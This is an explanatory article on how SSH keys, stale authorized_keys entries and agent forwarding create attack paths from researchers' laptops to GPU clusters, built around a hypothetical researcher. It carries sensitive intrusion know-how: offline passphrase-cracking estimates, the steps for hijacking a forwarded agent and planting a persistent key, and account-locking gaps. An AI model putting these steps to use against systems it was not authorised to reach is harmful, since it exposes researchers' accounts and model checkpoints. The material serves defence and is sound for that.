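# SSH Keys and Agent Forwarding as Attack Paths from Research Laptops to GPU Clusters

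## How SSH keys connect a research laptop to a GPU cluster

Secure Shell (SSH) is an encrypted protocol for logging in to remote computers and running commands on them. Researchers who train AI models use it to connect from a laptop to a GPU cluster, a group of linked servers with the graphics processors that do the training. SSH users can prove their identity with a password, but many clusters use a pair of mathematically linked keys instead. The private key, which is kept secret, usually sits in a file on the laptop, and the server keeps a copy of the public key. Keys spare people from typing passwords, but access to a whole cluster can then depend on one small file.

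### How a key logs someone in

Before any user logs in, the laptop and the server agree on encryption for the connection. The laptop checks the server's own key against a list of servers it has met before, and both ends compute a session identifier, a value that belongs to that one connection. Only then does the user have to prove anything. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol*, set out the internet standard for this stage. A public-key login goes like this:

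1. The laptop names the account it wants and the public key it proposes to use. It can stop here and ask whether the server would accept that key, which saves the user from unlocking a key for nothing.
2. The server looks up the public key among those that the account allows.
3. The laptop uses the private key to sign a block of data made up of the session identifier, the user name, the service it wants, the signing algorithm and the public key.
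4. The server checks that the key is acceptable for the account and that the signature is correct. If both checks succeed, the key has done its job, though the server may go on to demand something more, such as a one-time code.

Because the session identifier is part of the signed data, a recorded signature is worthless in any other connection. The private key itself never crosses the network. (Anyone who learned SSH from older material may remember a different exchange. Columbia University's *Secure Shell*, a lecture from 2006, covers the original protocol, in which the server encrypted a random 256-bit number with the user's public key and the client had to decrypt it and send back a hash.)

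All of this holds up well against eavesdroppers, but the server verifies only that someone able to use the private key requested access to this account in this session. As Ylonen and Lonvick write, "the possession of a private key serves as authentication". The server doesn't identify who used the key. It can see the network address the request came from, but it ignores the address when checking the key unless an administrator has configured it to do otherwise.

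### The pieces on either end

Most research machines run OpenSSH, a free implementation from the OpenBSD project. Its users make a key pair with a small program, ssh-keygen, which writes two files into a directory named .ssh inside the user's home directory. One file holds the private key and the other holds the public key, which the user then copies to the server, as OpenBSD's *ssh* manual page explains. (A hardware-bound key is the exception: a security token or chip keeps the secret and does the signing, so nobody can copy it.)

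When ssh-keygen creates the key pair, it prompts for a passphrase, which encrypts the private key file. A thief who copies the encrypted file still has to guess the passphrase. Users can leave the passphrase empty, according to Arch Linux's *ssh-keygen* manual page, but then anyone who copies the file can use the key.

On the server, the public key becomes one line in authorized_keys, a text file in the user's account that lists every key allowed to log in to it. Tatu Ylonen, who wrote the first version of SSH, points out in *What Every CISO Must Know About SSH Keys* (2017) that an account usually has one password but can have any number of authorized keys. OpenBSD's manual page for the server program, *sshd*, describes options that can be added to a line so that the server accepts the key only from certain addresses, only for one fixed command, or only until a set date. A line has none of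 these limits unless someone adds them.

An SSH agent is a program that holds unlocked private keys in memory and signs login requests for the user, who then doesn't have to type a passphrase at each login. Other programs communicate with it through a socket, a communication point in the file system that only that user is supposed to be able to access. By default, the agent keeps a key for as long as it runs. OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual page gives the default maximum lifetime as "forever".

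A user who has logged in to one remote machine may want to connect from there to another. Agent forwarding lets the first machine send signing requests back to the agent on the laptop, so the user doesn't have to leave a private key on that machine. OpenBSD advises caution because anyone who can override file permissions on the first machine can use the agent too.

As an alternative, OpenBSD suggests going through a jump host, a server that users pass through to reach machines on an internal network. The laptop connects to the jump host, which relays traffic to the cluster, and then logs in to the cluster through that relay. All the signing happens on the laptop, so the jump host never needs to use the user's agent for the second login.

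An SSH certificate is a public key signed by an authority that the server trusts, usually with named users and an expiry time. The server needs one entry for the authority instead of a line for every user's key. A certificate with an expiry time also stops working without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

### From the laptop to the GPUs

The general layout of clusters is fairly standard. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a system into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks, so everything a researcher does on the cluster starts there.

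At some sites, users first connect to a jump host. CSCS, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, makes every user connect through one. CSCS's *Using SSH* lets users either use the relay method or log in to the jump host with agent forwarding on and then log in again from there. MPCDF, the Max Planck Society's computing centre in Germany, runs two gateway machines for the same purpose and reboots each once a week. Commercial providers may skip this step. In a tutorial from CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, the user connects directly from the local machine to the login node's external address.

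The login node is a shared server where users edit code, manage files and submit jobs. It isn't meant for heavy computation, and many people are logged in to it at once. Guo and colleagues note that users in the access zone can see each other's commands and submitted jobs, and may be able to use network ports that others open.

From the login node, users submit jobs to a scheduler, most often Slurm. The scheduler queues each job until enough compute nodes, the machines with the GPUs, are free, then starts it on them. A large system can have tens of thousands of GPUs. At the University of Virginia, for example, users can reach the login nodes directly but get to the compute nodes only through the scheduler.

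Home directories usually live on a network file system that the login nodes and compute nodes all mount. Purdue RCAC, Purdue University's research computing centre, tells its new users that a file created in their home directory on a login node is also there on the other nodes. This is convenient for training data, but the home directory also contains the .ssh directory. A private key that a researcher leaves there is therefore present on every node, and a new line in authorized_keys takes effect on every node that accepts SSH logins and reads that file. The Columbia lecturer warned in 2006 that someone listening to the file system's network traffic could pick up an unencrypted private key, and gave this as a reason to use passphrases.

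The barriers inside a cluster can also be weak. The operating system on each node enforces who may read which files, so whoever controls the operating system controls the files. Guo and colleagues add that, depending on configuration, having root (the administrator account with full control) on one compute node may amount to having root on every system in the cluster. This isn't true everywhere, so it is one of the first things to ask about a site.

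### Why researchers collect keys

Nobody sets out to own nine SSH keys. They pile up because each service asks for one.

Researchers often need SSH keys to log in to clusters. CSCS doesn't allow password login over SSH and accepts only keys that it has signed, for one day at a time by default. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) doesn't give passwords to accounts from its newer user portal, so their users can log in only with a key, according to FAU's *SSH* page. A researcher with time on two clusters has two sets of rules to follow and often ends up with two keys. Renting GPUs adds more keys. Lambda, which rents out GPU servers on demand, requires customers to add a key to their workspace before they can launch a machine, according to its *Connecting to an instance* page.

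Code hosting works the same way. According to GitHub's *About SSH* page, the user generates a private key, adds it to the SSH agent and registers the public key with their account. As keys accumulate in the agent, logins can start to fail. CSCS lists "too many authentication failures" as a known issue and suggests that the user may have too many keys loaded. The client offers them one after another until the server refuses further attempts.

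A script that copies results at 3 a.m. can't type a passphrase or approve a prompt on a phone. Ylonen calls unattended access the primary reason for using public-key login, and mentions one large bank with more than five million automated key logins a day. Some research centres restrict the keys used for this. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication* requires users with unattended workflows to apply for access to special nodes that don't ask for a second factor. These nodes accept only keys with three limits: no forwarding or interactive terminal, a narrow range of source addresses, and one fixed command, which can be a wrapper that allows only file transfers. The nodes also ignore users' own authorized_keys files. This setup is much stricter than a plain key in a home directory, which is what a researcher in a hurry will make.

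Keys are easy to add to authorized_keys, but they stay there until someone remembers to remove them, and the file gives little help with that. Each line has a comment field, but the server ignores it and nothing requires it to name an owner or a purpose. An administrator can list every key that opens an account but, as Ylonen observes, can never fully establish who has a copy of the private key. Security teams call this accumulation key sprawl. Ylonen reports that in many of the cases he analysed, about 90 percent of the authorized keys were no longer in use, because the employee had left or the need had ended and nobody had removed the access. He was chief executive of SSH Communications Security, which sells key management software, and he gives no sample or method beyond a mention of log data, so the figure is better read as a practitioner's impression than as a measurement.

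### One researcher, two clusters

Suppose a researcher named Ruth has two private keys on her laptop. The first has a passphrase, which she enters every morning to load the key into her SSH agent. The second has no passphrase because she made it for a nightly script. She later copied it to one of her two clusters so that jobs there could send data to the other.

The first cluster belongs to a research centre. Ruth reaches its shared login node through a jump host, and she keeps agent forwarding on to pull her training code from a code host while logged in. Her authorized_keys file there still contains the public key from the laptop she handed back two years ago. The second cluster is rented, and its login node is exposed to the internet. Training runs on both clusters save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights at some stage of training, to an online store. The access token for the store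 is in a file in her home directory on each cluster, where her jobs can read it.

Ruth isn't unusually careless. GitHub instructs users to add their keys to the agent, and CSCS documents agent forwarding as one of two normal ways to log in. In CoreWeave's tutorial, users save software registry passwords and access keys in a file in their home directory, much as Ruth does with her token. She took a shortcut when she copied the unprotected key to a cluster, but it solved a real problem at the time.

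Ruth's setup has three weaknesses. One key has no passphrase, so anyone who copies it from the laptop or the first cluster can log in with it. The leftover line in authorized_keys lets anyone with the old laptop's key log in until someone deletes that line, and an intruder who gets into the account can add another. While Ruth forwards her agent to the shared login node, anyone with root there can use it to authenticate as her. All three weaknesses can help an intruder spread from one machine to the next, which defenders call lateral movement. An added line in authorized_keys also gives the intruder persistence, meaning access that continues after a reboot, a password change, or even the discovery of the break-in.

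### What the evidence can show

Whether any of this happens often enough to worry about is a separate question, and the several kinds of evidence on it can't substitute for each other. The firmest is analysis of the protocol and the manuals, which establishes what an intruder with a given foothold can do but not how often anyone does it. Counts of keys in use show how much exposure exists in the audited organisations, but not whether an attacker ever used any of those keys, and the people counting sometimes sell a fix for the problem.

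Incident reports show that real intruders used a given path. But they cover only intrusions that the victims noticed, investigated and chose to disclose, and an investigator may never find out how the first key leaked. Malware analysis shows what attackers think is worth stealing. A program that copies the contents of .ssh from every machine it infects is good evidence that someone wants keys, but it doesn't prove that anyone has used a stolen key to get into a GPU cluster.

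Sites that have changed their practice can report whether short-lived certificates or closer monitoring are workable, and how many user complaints and how much support work they create. Sites will find it much harder to prove that the change prevented a break-in, since a site may go years without one anyway. Official guidance deserves some weight because it reflects the judgement of people who may have seen incidents they can't discuss. But it is easy to count twice, because it often rests on the same public incidents and vendor figures that a reader has already considered.

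## What the design lets a stolen key or a leftover access entry do

A thief can copy the private key file from a laptop, and a server can keep accepting a public key long after anyone needs it. The OpenSSH manuals and source code are enough to establish most of the consequences, without reports of real break-ins.

### A copied private key

Ruth would probably never notice that someone had copied her unprotected key, because the original stays where it was. The thief can log in to any account that lists the matching public key and do whatever Ruth can do there, unless the server also requires something like a one-time code. In its server manual, OpenBSD warns that a stolen key lets an intruder "log in from anywhere in the world". If Ruth adds a passphrase afterwards, she encrypts only her own file, so the thief's copy still works until someone removes the public key from every server.

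If the key file has had a passphrase from the start, the thief has to guess it. OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.key* describes a file with a readable header and an encrypted remainder. The header contains the public key, the name of the cipher, and the salt and round count used to turn the passphrase into an encryption key. The salt is a random value that stops an attacker from reusing work between files. The thief can therefore test guesses on their own hardware, where no server counts the failures. Even before guessing, the thief can find out where the key works by asking servers whether they would accept the public key.

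OpenSSH makes each guess slow on purpose. It uses a variant of bcrypt, a password-hashing function with a deliberately expensive set-up step. The code, by Unangst (2013), in *bcrypt_pbkdf.c*, works like this:

1. It hashes the passphrase and the salt to a fixed length.
2. It mixes both into the internal tables of a cipher, 64 times over, and encrypts a fixed text with the result.
3. It repeats step 2 for the set number of rounds, using each output to make the next salt, and combines all the outputs into one 32-byte block.
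4. The default cipher needs 48 bytes (a 32-byte key and a 16-byte starting value), so the code produces a second block in the same way. It interleaves the two blocks so that an attacker can't save half the work by computing only one.

The default is 24 rounds, according to OpenBSD's *sshkey.c*. A copy of the ssh-keygen manual page from December 2025 still lists 16, which was the default until OpenSSH's *release 9.4* raised it. One guess therefore takes 24 × 2 × 64 = 3,072 passes of mixing.

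In January 2024 Acceis, a French security company, attacked a key with these defaults on an ordinary laptop and managed about 38 guesses a second. Graphics cards are much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card, computed 304,800 standard bcrypt hashes a second. That benchmark uses 32 passes per hash, and speed falls roughly in proportion as the passes increase. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025) reports about 9,900 hashes a second with 1,024 passes. An OpenSSH guess needs 96 times as many passes as the benchmark, so one card should manage about 3,200 guesses a second, though this figure is calculated rather than measured. When Acceis tried the program behind the benchmark, it couldn't attack a default OpenSSH key.

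The table applies these speeds to three passphrases. The first is an example from Acceis, and its times assume the attacker tries the leaked list in order. The times for the other two are averages, since an attacker can expect to succeed halfway through the possibilities.

| Passphrase | Laptop | One RTX 5090 | 1,000 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "test12345", number 385,742 in a list of leaked passwords | 3 hours | 2 minutes | under a second |
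| Eight random lowercase letters | 87 years | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Four random words from a list of 7,776 | 1.5 million years | 18,000 years | 18 years |

A fifth random word multiplies the last row by 7,776. An intruder who is already inside a GPU cluster may have access to a thousand cards. In the tests that Tom's Hardware reports, Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, ran bcrypt at about 90 percent of the gaming card's speed.

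The words have to be random, because English prose has only one or two bits of unpredictability per character, according to the ssh-keygen manual page. At one bit, a 30-character sentence is one of about a billion plausible ones. If an attacker could rank sentences well enough to try only those, a single card would need two days on average to find the right one.

Old key files are a worse problem because, before the current format, OpenSSH derived the encryption key with MD5, a very fast hash. Unangst estimates that a few graphics cards could try billions of guesses a second. At one billion a second, a passphrase of eight random letters would take under two minutes to guess on average, and one of four random words about three weeks. Changing the passphrase with a current version of ssh-keygen rewrites the file in the new format, but doesn't change existing copies.

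### Finding the servers that accept it

A private key file doesn't list the servers that accept it, but other files in the same directory often do. To save researchers from typing connection details every time, the client's configuration file can give each cluster a short name and store its real address, the user name, any jump host, and the key file to use. The public key file usually ends in a comment, which ssh-keygen sets by default to the names of the user and machine that created the key.

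The laptop's known_hosts file lists servers it has connected to before. When the user connects to a new server, the SSH client adds a line with the server's name or address and its public key. The file doesn't record which username or private key worked, but a thief with one key and a list of twelve servers can try the key on all of them.

OpenSSH can replace the names and addresses in known_hosts with hashes. The client can still check a server whose name the user types, but someone reading the file can't see the name. This protection is fairly weak. Openwall's *OffensiveCon2024 Password Cracking* (2024) lists hashed known_hosts files among the things an attacker can guess offline, and server names are much easier to guess than good passphrases. There are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. Hashing also leaves the server's public key readable, so an attacker who has collected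 keys from servers on the internet can look for a match. When a user hashes an existing file with ssh-keygen, the program keeps the original in the same directory with .old added to its name. The names stay readable until the user deletes that copy, and the SSH configuration file may still list them afterward.

### A line in authorized_keys

By default, the server accepts a listed key forever and doesn't track when it was last used. Resetting the account's password doesn't revoke the key, because Linux stores passwords separately and the server doesn't use them when it checks a key.

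By default, OpenSSH ignores authorized_keys if other users can write to the file, the .ssh directory or the home directory. This stops a colleague with an ordinary account from gaining access by adding a key to Ruth's file. It doesn't stop an intruder who is already running commands as Ruth, because they can edit the file with her permissions.

A line added to `authorized_keys` in a network-mounted home directory works on every node that accepts it, and the shared storage also makes it harder to remove. If administrators reinstall a compromised compute node, the line survives because it was never stored on that node. Restoring the home directory from a backup can also bring back a deleted line.

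The number of lines in authorized_keys isn't always the number of keys that can open the account. By default, the server also reads a second file, authorized_keys2, in the same directory. One option also marks the key on a line as a certificate authority, and the server then accepts certificates signed by that authority.

### Which ways of disabling an account work

When someone leaves, an administrator has several ways to shut the account, and some of them leave the keys working.

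| Measure | Effect on key logins |
|---|---|
| Reset the password | None |
| Lock the password | Usually none on Linux |
| Replace the login shell with one that refuses logins | Blocks a normal session, but may leave forwarding available |
| Expire the account | Blocks new logins |
| Disable the user in a central directory | Blocks new logins on servers that check the directory |
| Remove lines from authorized_keys | Blocks those keys only |

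Locking an account with the passwd command puts an exclamation mark in front of the stored password hash, so that no password can match it. But Arch Linux warns in the command's manual page that this "does not disable the account" and that an SSH key may still work. Red Hat documents the same behaviour for local accounts on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, even when the system locked the account automatically after too many failed logins. The problem doesn't affect users from Red Hat's central directory service.

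Whether someone can use a key to log in to a locked account depends on whether OpenSSH uses PAM, the framework through which most Linux systems check accounts. With PAM on, a locked account counts as one that has no password, so a key still works, as arlimus explains in *SSH and locked users*. With PAM off, OpenSSH refuses key logins to a locked account too, according to a contributor to *Linux locked accounts and PAM*, a mailing-list thread from 2008. An administrator who learned on one kind of system can easily be wrong about whether locking an account blocks keys on the other.

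Changing the login shell is only a partial measure. A customer whose question appears in Red Hat's *How to completely disable a RHEL user account* rejects it because it affects only interactive logins, but a shell that refuses everything also blocks most commands, since OpenSSH runs them through the login shell. Relaying a connection through the server needs no shell, however, so a former user might still be able to reach machines on the internal network.

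Expiring an account is the reliable way to disable it on Linux. In *HOWTO Disable Accounts on GNU/Linux Systems*, Proulx (2021) expired a test account, and the server immediately refused SSH logins and the account's scheduled tasks stopped running. Proulx also recommends renaming authorized_keys, because every key in it would work again if someone re-enabled the account by mistake.

Neither locking nor expiry ends sessions that are already running, so the administrator has to end those separately (Simplified Guide, *How to lock a user account in Linux*).

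### Shared and service accounts

All of this assumes that each account belongs to one person. Suppose Ruth's group also has a shared account that owns its training datasets, and seven people have keys to it. Nobody can expire that account when Ruth leaves, because six people and a nightly transfer still use it. Someone has to find her key's entry among the others and remove it, and the comments on the keys may give only the name of a laptop.

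Removing Ruth's access is harder if the group shared one private key, because no line in `authorized_keys` is hers alone. The group has to make a new key, install it everywhere the old one is used, and delete the old line. This usually breaks something, often a script whose author has also left, so the group is tempted to leave the old key in place.

Locked passwords are also hard to interpret on service accounts, which run programs and have no human owner. Yefimov (2008), in the same mailing-list thread, gives the example of a backup account that nobody can log in to with a password but that another machine reaches with a key. Such an account normally has a locked password, so an auditor can't take the lock as a sign that the account is closed.

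### Keys for jobs inside a cluster

Large training jobs run on many nodes at once. A scheduler such as Slurm can start the processes on each node itself, but some launch programs use SSH, so the first node has to log in to the others with nobody there to type a passphrase. A common solution is to create a key pair without a passphrase in the user's home directory and add the public key to their authorized_keys file. Some sites have a script that does this the first time a user logs in, so a researcher can have such a key without knowing it.

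The shared home directory makes this arrangement convenient, but it also puts an unencrypted private key next to the authorized_keys file that grants it access. If the login node also reads that file, a key made for traffic between compute nodes works from the internet too, unless the site requires a second factor or blocks outside connections. Anyone who copies the home directory or finds it in an old backup can then log in to the account.

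A site can limit such a key to the cluster's own addresses, which makes a copy useless from outside but still lets an intruder on one node use it to reach the rest. Host-based authentication needs no user keys. Each node identifies itself with its own key, and the other nodes trust it to identify the connecting user correctly. An intruder with root on one trusted node can therefore impersonate any ordinary user. Starting processes through the scheduler avoids both problems if the researchers' software supports it.

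### Limits on a key, and lists of revoked ones

OpenSSH offers four main options for narrowing what a line in authorized_keys allows. All of them are worth using, and each has a gap.

**expiry-time** sets a date, with an optional time, after which the server refuses the key. It would have blocked the key from Ruth's old laptop if she had known two years earlier when she would return the laptop. The line stays in the file after it expires, and anyone who can edit the file can change the date.

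With the **from** option, the server accepts the key only from listed addresses or host names. This suits a script on a fixed server much better than a researcher who works from home, conferences and trains. It does not stop an intruder who uses the key from a permitted machine, including the laptop it came from.

**command** makes the server run one fixed command and ignore any command the client asked for. The client can still request forwarding, and in April OpenSSH (2026) added a warning about this to the manual entry for the equivalent server-wide setting. The fixed command can also expose other keys if, for example, it sends a copy of every home directory to whoever connects. A thief with the restricted key then gets all the private keys stored in those directories.

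The **restrict** option turns off forwarding, interactive terminals and the user's start-up script, and anything future versions add to the set. On its own, it still lets the key's holder run any command that doesn't need a terminal, so it works best with a fixed command.

All four share a weakness. The user normally owns the file, so an intruder in the account can delete the options or add a new line without them. A site can prevent this by having the server read keys from a location that only administrators can change, much as the Digital Research Alliance of Canada does on its automation nodes, which ignore users' own files.

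A key revocation list is a file of keys and certificates that the server must refuse, even if authorized_keys allows them. An administrator builds it with ssh-keygen and names it in the server's configuration, and the listed keys then stop working for every account on that server. This is the quickest way to block a key that somebody has copied into forty accounts. Since April 2026 the server can read several lists at once, so a site could use its own list alongside a partner's.

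But a revocation list works only on servers that have an up-to-date copy, and it doesn't end open sessions. The administrator also needs to know which keys to put on it. A site that deletes a departing user's authorized_keys file before recording the contents may lose that information. The list also can't include a key that an intruder added and nobody has found.

### What remains when Ruth leaves

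Ruth takes a job elsewhere. The IT department wipes her current laptop, and on Friday an administrator at the research centre locks her password.

Her authorized_keys file there still lists two keys, one from each laptop. Wiping the current laptop destroyed one copy of its key, but Ruth may have a backup at home. Nobody remembers what happened to the old laptop's disk. If the centre's servers use PAM and don't require a second factor, either key still gives access to her account.

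On Monday a colleague notices the mistake and expires the account on the jump host and the cluster. New logins stop, but a session that Ruth left open on the login node continues until someone ends it. Her home directory also stays on the disk, and it contains the private key, without a passphrase, that her jobs used to send data to the rented cluster. The research centre has no authority over the accounts on that cluster. Until somebody removes that key from the rented account, anyone with root at the centre can use it, and so can anyone who copied it earlier. Once logged in, they can read the access token that Ruth saved in the rented account and fetch the group's checkpoints from the online store. If they have read her home directory at the centre, they don't need to log in, because it also contains a copy of the token.

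The group's shared dataset account still accepts her key as well. Nobody has touched it, because it isn't Ruth's account.

Six months later she returns as a visiting collaborator. The administrator re-enables her account, and the key from the laptop she handed back two and a half years ago works again.

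## What agent forwarding exposes on a shared login node

While Ruth works on the research centre's login node with agent forwarding on, programs there can use the agent on her laptop to sign with her main private key, even though she never copied that key to the centre. An intruder who controls the login node can do the same without the key file or its passphrase.

### One forwarded signature

Take a morning before Ruth left. She has unlocked her key, connected to the login node, and wants the latest version of her training code from the code host. Miller (2026), in *SSH Agent Protocol*, sets out how a request travels to her laptop and back:

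1. Ruth's SSH client opens a session on the login node. Before it starts a shell, it asks the server to forward her agent.
2. The server creates a socket on the login node for Ruth's account alone and puts its location in an environment variable. Every program she starts in that session inherits the variable.
3. She runs git to fetch the code. Git starts a second SSH client, this one on the login node, which connects to the code host and uses the variable to find the socket.
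4. The server opens a new channel to the laptop inside Ruth's existing SSH connection, and the client on the laptop joins that channel to her agent.
5. The client on the login node asks the agent which public keys it has and picks one that the code host accepts. It then sends a signing request with that public key and the login data, which includes the session identifier of the new connection to the code host.
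6. The agent on the laptop signs the data and returns the signature. The client on the login node passes it to the code host, and the login succeeds.

The agent protocol has no login step of its own, so any program that can reach the agent can normally get signatures from it. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 agents and found that none checked the data before signing it. OpenSSH's agent does check the data when the user has limited a key to certain destinations, but that takes extra setup. Without such a check, an intruder can get a signature on anything, not only on a login. If Ruth uses the same key to sign changes to her code, the intruder can sign changes in her name.

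### Who else can reach the socket

File permissions keep colleagues with ordinary accounts out of Ruth's socket, but they don't apply to root. Clockwork's *When ForwardAgent Can’t Be Trusted* explains how root can find any logged-in user's socket. Some systems also check the identity of the connecting program, but root can run a program as Ruth. Root also controls the server process that relays requests to her laptop, so no setting on the login node can keep root out.

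An intruder without root can also open the socket if they can run commands as Ruth, since the socket belongs to her account. Suppose an intruder has the key from her old laptop, and the research centre still accepts it. The old key may not work anywhere else, but the intruder can log in to her account at the centre and wait. When Ruth next connects with forwarding on, they can use every key in her agent.

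The number of people at risk depends on how many share the machine. Embrace The Red's *TTP Diaries*, notes by a security tester who simulates attacks, describes jump hosts with many users as the typical place for this technique. A login node is just as suitable. If sixty people are logged in and fifteen forward their agents, an intruder with root can use the keys of all fifteen, some of which will open accounts at other institutions.

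Some users forward their agents without choosing to. Of the 24 SSH clients that Bäumer and colleagues tested, AbsoluteTelnet and Tectia SSH turned forwarding on by default, so every server the user connects to can access the agent. AbsoluteTelnet's developer intends to change this. OpenSSH leaves forwarding off by default, but a user can turn it on for all servers with one line in the configuration file. Turning it on only for named machines is much safer.

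Administrators can also refuse agent forwarding on the server, but an intruder with root can change that setting. One such setting, DisableForwarding, also failed to block agent forwarding until OpenSSH fixed the bug in April 2025. The laptop is the dependable place to block forwarding, because the protocol requires a client to reject agent connections that its user hasn't authorised.

### Use of the key, but not a copy

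The agent protocol has messages for adding, listing and removing keys and for requesting signatures, but none for exporting a private key. When Ruth disconnects, the server process that handled her connection exits and deletes the socket, as the programmer jmmv shows in a walk-through. The intruder then can't get another signature until she reconnects. This is an advantage over leaving a private key on the cluster.

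Ruth may fetch code only twice a day, but if her laptop stays connected from nine to six, her agent is available for nine hours. Miller's specification lets a client keep accepting agent requests after the session that asked for forwarding has closed, so closing one terminal window may not cut off access to her agent if other sessions share the connection. SSH needs the user's signature only at login, so if the intruder has used Ruth's agent to open a session on another server, that session continues after she disconnects.

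A flaw in how an agent makes signatures can also let an intruder who has access only to the agent compute the private key. Bäumer and colleagues found such a flaw in PuTTY, a popular SSH client for Windows. Each ECDSA signature needs an unpredictable secret number, but for keys on the P-521 curve, the first nine bits of PuTTY's number were always zero. The researchers could compute the private key from 58 signatures more than half the time and from 60 signatures always, with at most 67 seconds of computation. PuTTY's own agent generated the numbers in the same way, so an intruder on a login node could have collected 60 signatures from a forwarded agent and computed the key. PuTTY fixed the flaw in version 0.81, but the update can't protect an old key if someone has already collected enough signatures made with it.

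### From a short hijack to lasting access

Suppose that Ruth has deleted the unprotected key she once left in her home directory at the centre, but that her main key opens her account on the rented cluster as well as the code host. An intruder with root on the centre's login node could proceed like this:

1. The intruder waits until Ruth connects with forwarding on.
2. They use her agent to log in to the rented cluster as her.
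3. They add their own public key to her authorized_keys file there.
4. They log out, and from then on log in with their own private key.

The intruder needs Ruth's agent for only one signature, to log in to another organisation's cluster as her. Adding their own public key to her `authorized_keys` file there could take less than a minute. After that, the intruder can log in even when Ruth is disconnected. The added key stays in the file if she replaces her own. It also still works if the centre discovers the break-in and reinstalls its login node, because the file is on the other organisation's cluster.

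The break-in is also hard to detect from either end. The rented cluster's log shows a login with Ruth's key from the research centre's address, just as it would if she had connected herself. The intruder's later logins use a different key, but an administrator would have to compare key fingerprints (short identifiers computed from public keys) to notice the change. The intruder could not have taken the third step if the rented cluster had read its keys from a location that users can't edit.

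An intruder used forwarded agents against the messaging project Matrix.org in 2019. Miller's *SSH agent restriction*, a 2022 document on OpenSSH's defences, calls the agent "a desirable and frequently-exploited target for attackers".

### Why people keep forwarding on

Researchers who work on a remote machine all day need to reach other machines from it. For Ruth, that mostly means the code host. As jmmv points out, she could copy her private key to the remote machine or make a new one there, but either would leave a key file on the cluster. Forwarding is more careful in one respect, because it doesn't leave a key file there.

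Other people have tasks that are harder to move back to a laptop. Readers commenting on *Restricting SSH agent keys* (Edge, 2022) mention tools that manage many servers from one machine, direct copies between two servers, and workplaces that don't trust laptops to hold proprietary source code. People at such workplaces have to check out the code on an internal machine, so they need a way to authenticate from there.

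OpenSSH is discouraging one of these uses. In October, OpenSSH (2026) began to phase out an option in its copying program, scp, that copies files directly between two servers, partly because it needs credentials on the server that runs the copy. By default, scp sends the data through the machine where the user runs it. That is fine for a few scripts, but users with several hundred gigabytes of checkpoints and a home internet connection have a good reason to keep copying directly.

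Long terminal sessions also encourage forwarding. Many researchers use tmux, which keeps a terminal session running on the server while they are disconnected. But reconnecting can break forwarding inside tmux, because programs there keep using the socket location from the connection in which they started. When Ruth reconnects, the server creates a new socket somewhere else, and git in her old session still tries to use the old one, which no longer exists.

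Some users get around this by keeping a link with a fixed name and pointing it at the newest socket each time they log in. jmmv wrote a small background program that listens at a fixed location and passes each request to whichever of the user's sockets still works. This program can open only sockets the user could already open, so it gives an intruder in the account no new rights. But a program the intruder left running there no longer has to look for a new socket each time Ruth logs in.

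Agent forwarding is not being phased out. The IETF's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (2026) made the agent protocol a published internet standard in May, and OpenSSH 10.3 had already added the standard's names for forwarding requests.

### Prompts, lifetimes and hardware touch

Any safeguard for Ruth has to let her fetch code on the login node while stopping an intruder with root access there from reaching the rented cluster.

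The agent can require Ruth to approve each signature in a window that opens on her laptop. She might be suspicious if one appeared while she was reading her email, but root can see when she runs git and send a request at the same moment, when she expects a window. Miller points out that the window can't show which server the signature is for or what path the request took, so she can't tell the intruder's request from her own. When a second window opens for git's real request, she will probably approve that too. A reader of Edge's article mentions Guardian Agent, a Stanford project whose prompts describe the request, but which had to use its own encrypted channel because the ordinary protocol didn't carry the details.

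Ruth can set the agent to delete her key after a fixed time, such as an hour after she loads it. That helps if she goes home and leaves the laptop connected. It does little against an intruder who is watching while she works, because the agent has to hold the key whenever she needs it and the intruder needs only one signature. She can also lock the agent with a passphrase when she takes a break, which has much the same benefit and limit.

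A hardware security key that requires a touch for each signature is somewhat better, because an attacker can't easily collect signatures in bulk or get any while Ruth is away from her desk. But the touch doesn't specify which server she wants to log in to. In a comment under Edge's article, Miller describes how an attacker can wait until the user is about to do something that needs a touch and "jump in first with their own request". Ruth's first touch then approves the attacker's request, and since nothing seems to happen, she touches the device again.

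### Separate agents and ProxyJump

Ruth could run a second agent that holds only a key for the code host, and forward that one. This would stop the intruder from reaching the rented cluster, as long as the new key isn't registered there. An SSH connection can forward only one agent, so her main keys would stay out of reach on that connection. The servers need no new software, but Ruth has to start the second agent, load the right key into it, and configure her client to forward it. Miller considered building this idea into OpenSSH by giving a single agent several sockets with different keys, but rejected it because it needed a lot of manual configuration and gave no cryptographic guarantee of where a key could be used.

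OpenSSH's ProxyJump setting uses the relay method that CSCS offers and keeps all the signing on the laptop. The SSH connection to the login node runs inside the connection to the jump host and has its own encryption. An intruder with root on the jump host could therefore block the traffic but couldn't read it or get a signature from Ruth's agent.

This requires the jump host to permit port forwarding, which some sites don't allow. Bäumer and colleagues note that administrators often disable it because people can also use it to carry data out of an organisation. Disabling it lowers the risk of leaks but pushes users towards agent forwarding, which raises the risk of hijacked agents. These sites could instead allow port forwarding only to the login nodes' addresses.

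Where ProxyJump is available, Ruth should use it to reach the login node. It doesn't help her fetch code, because git runs on the login node and connects to the code host from there. If she leaves agent forwarding on, ProxyJump protects her agent from the jump host but not from the login node.

A researcher could turn agent forwarding off if she fetched the code on her laptop and copied it to the login node, because all the signing would then happen on the laptop. She could also keep a key on the cluster that can only read one repository. An intruder could copy that key, but it would give access to much less than her agent does. Both options are less convenient than typing one command on the login node, which is probably why so few people use them.

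### Restricting a key to certain destinations

OpenSSH 8.9, from 2022, lets users tell the agent where it may use a key. When Ruth loads her key, she lists each permitted hop:

| Through | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Her laptop | Jump host | Start of the relay |
| Her laptop | Login node | Daily work |
| Her laptop | Rented cluster | Daily work |
| Login node | Code host | Fetching code |

The agent now needs to find out where a request came from and which server the signature is for. The older protocol told it neither. Miller describes three additions:

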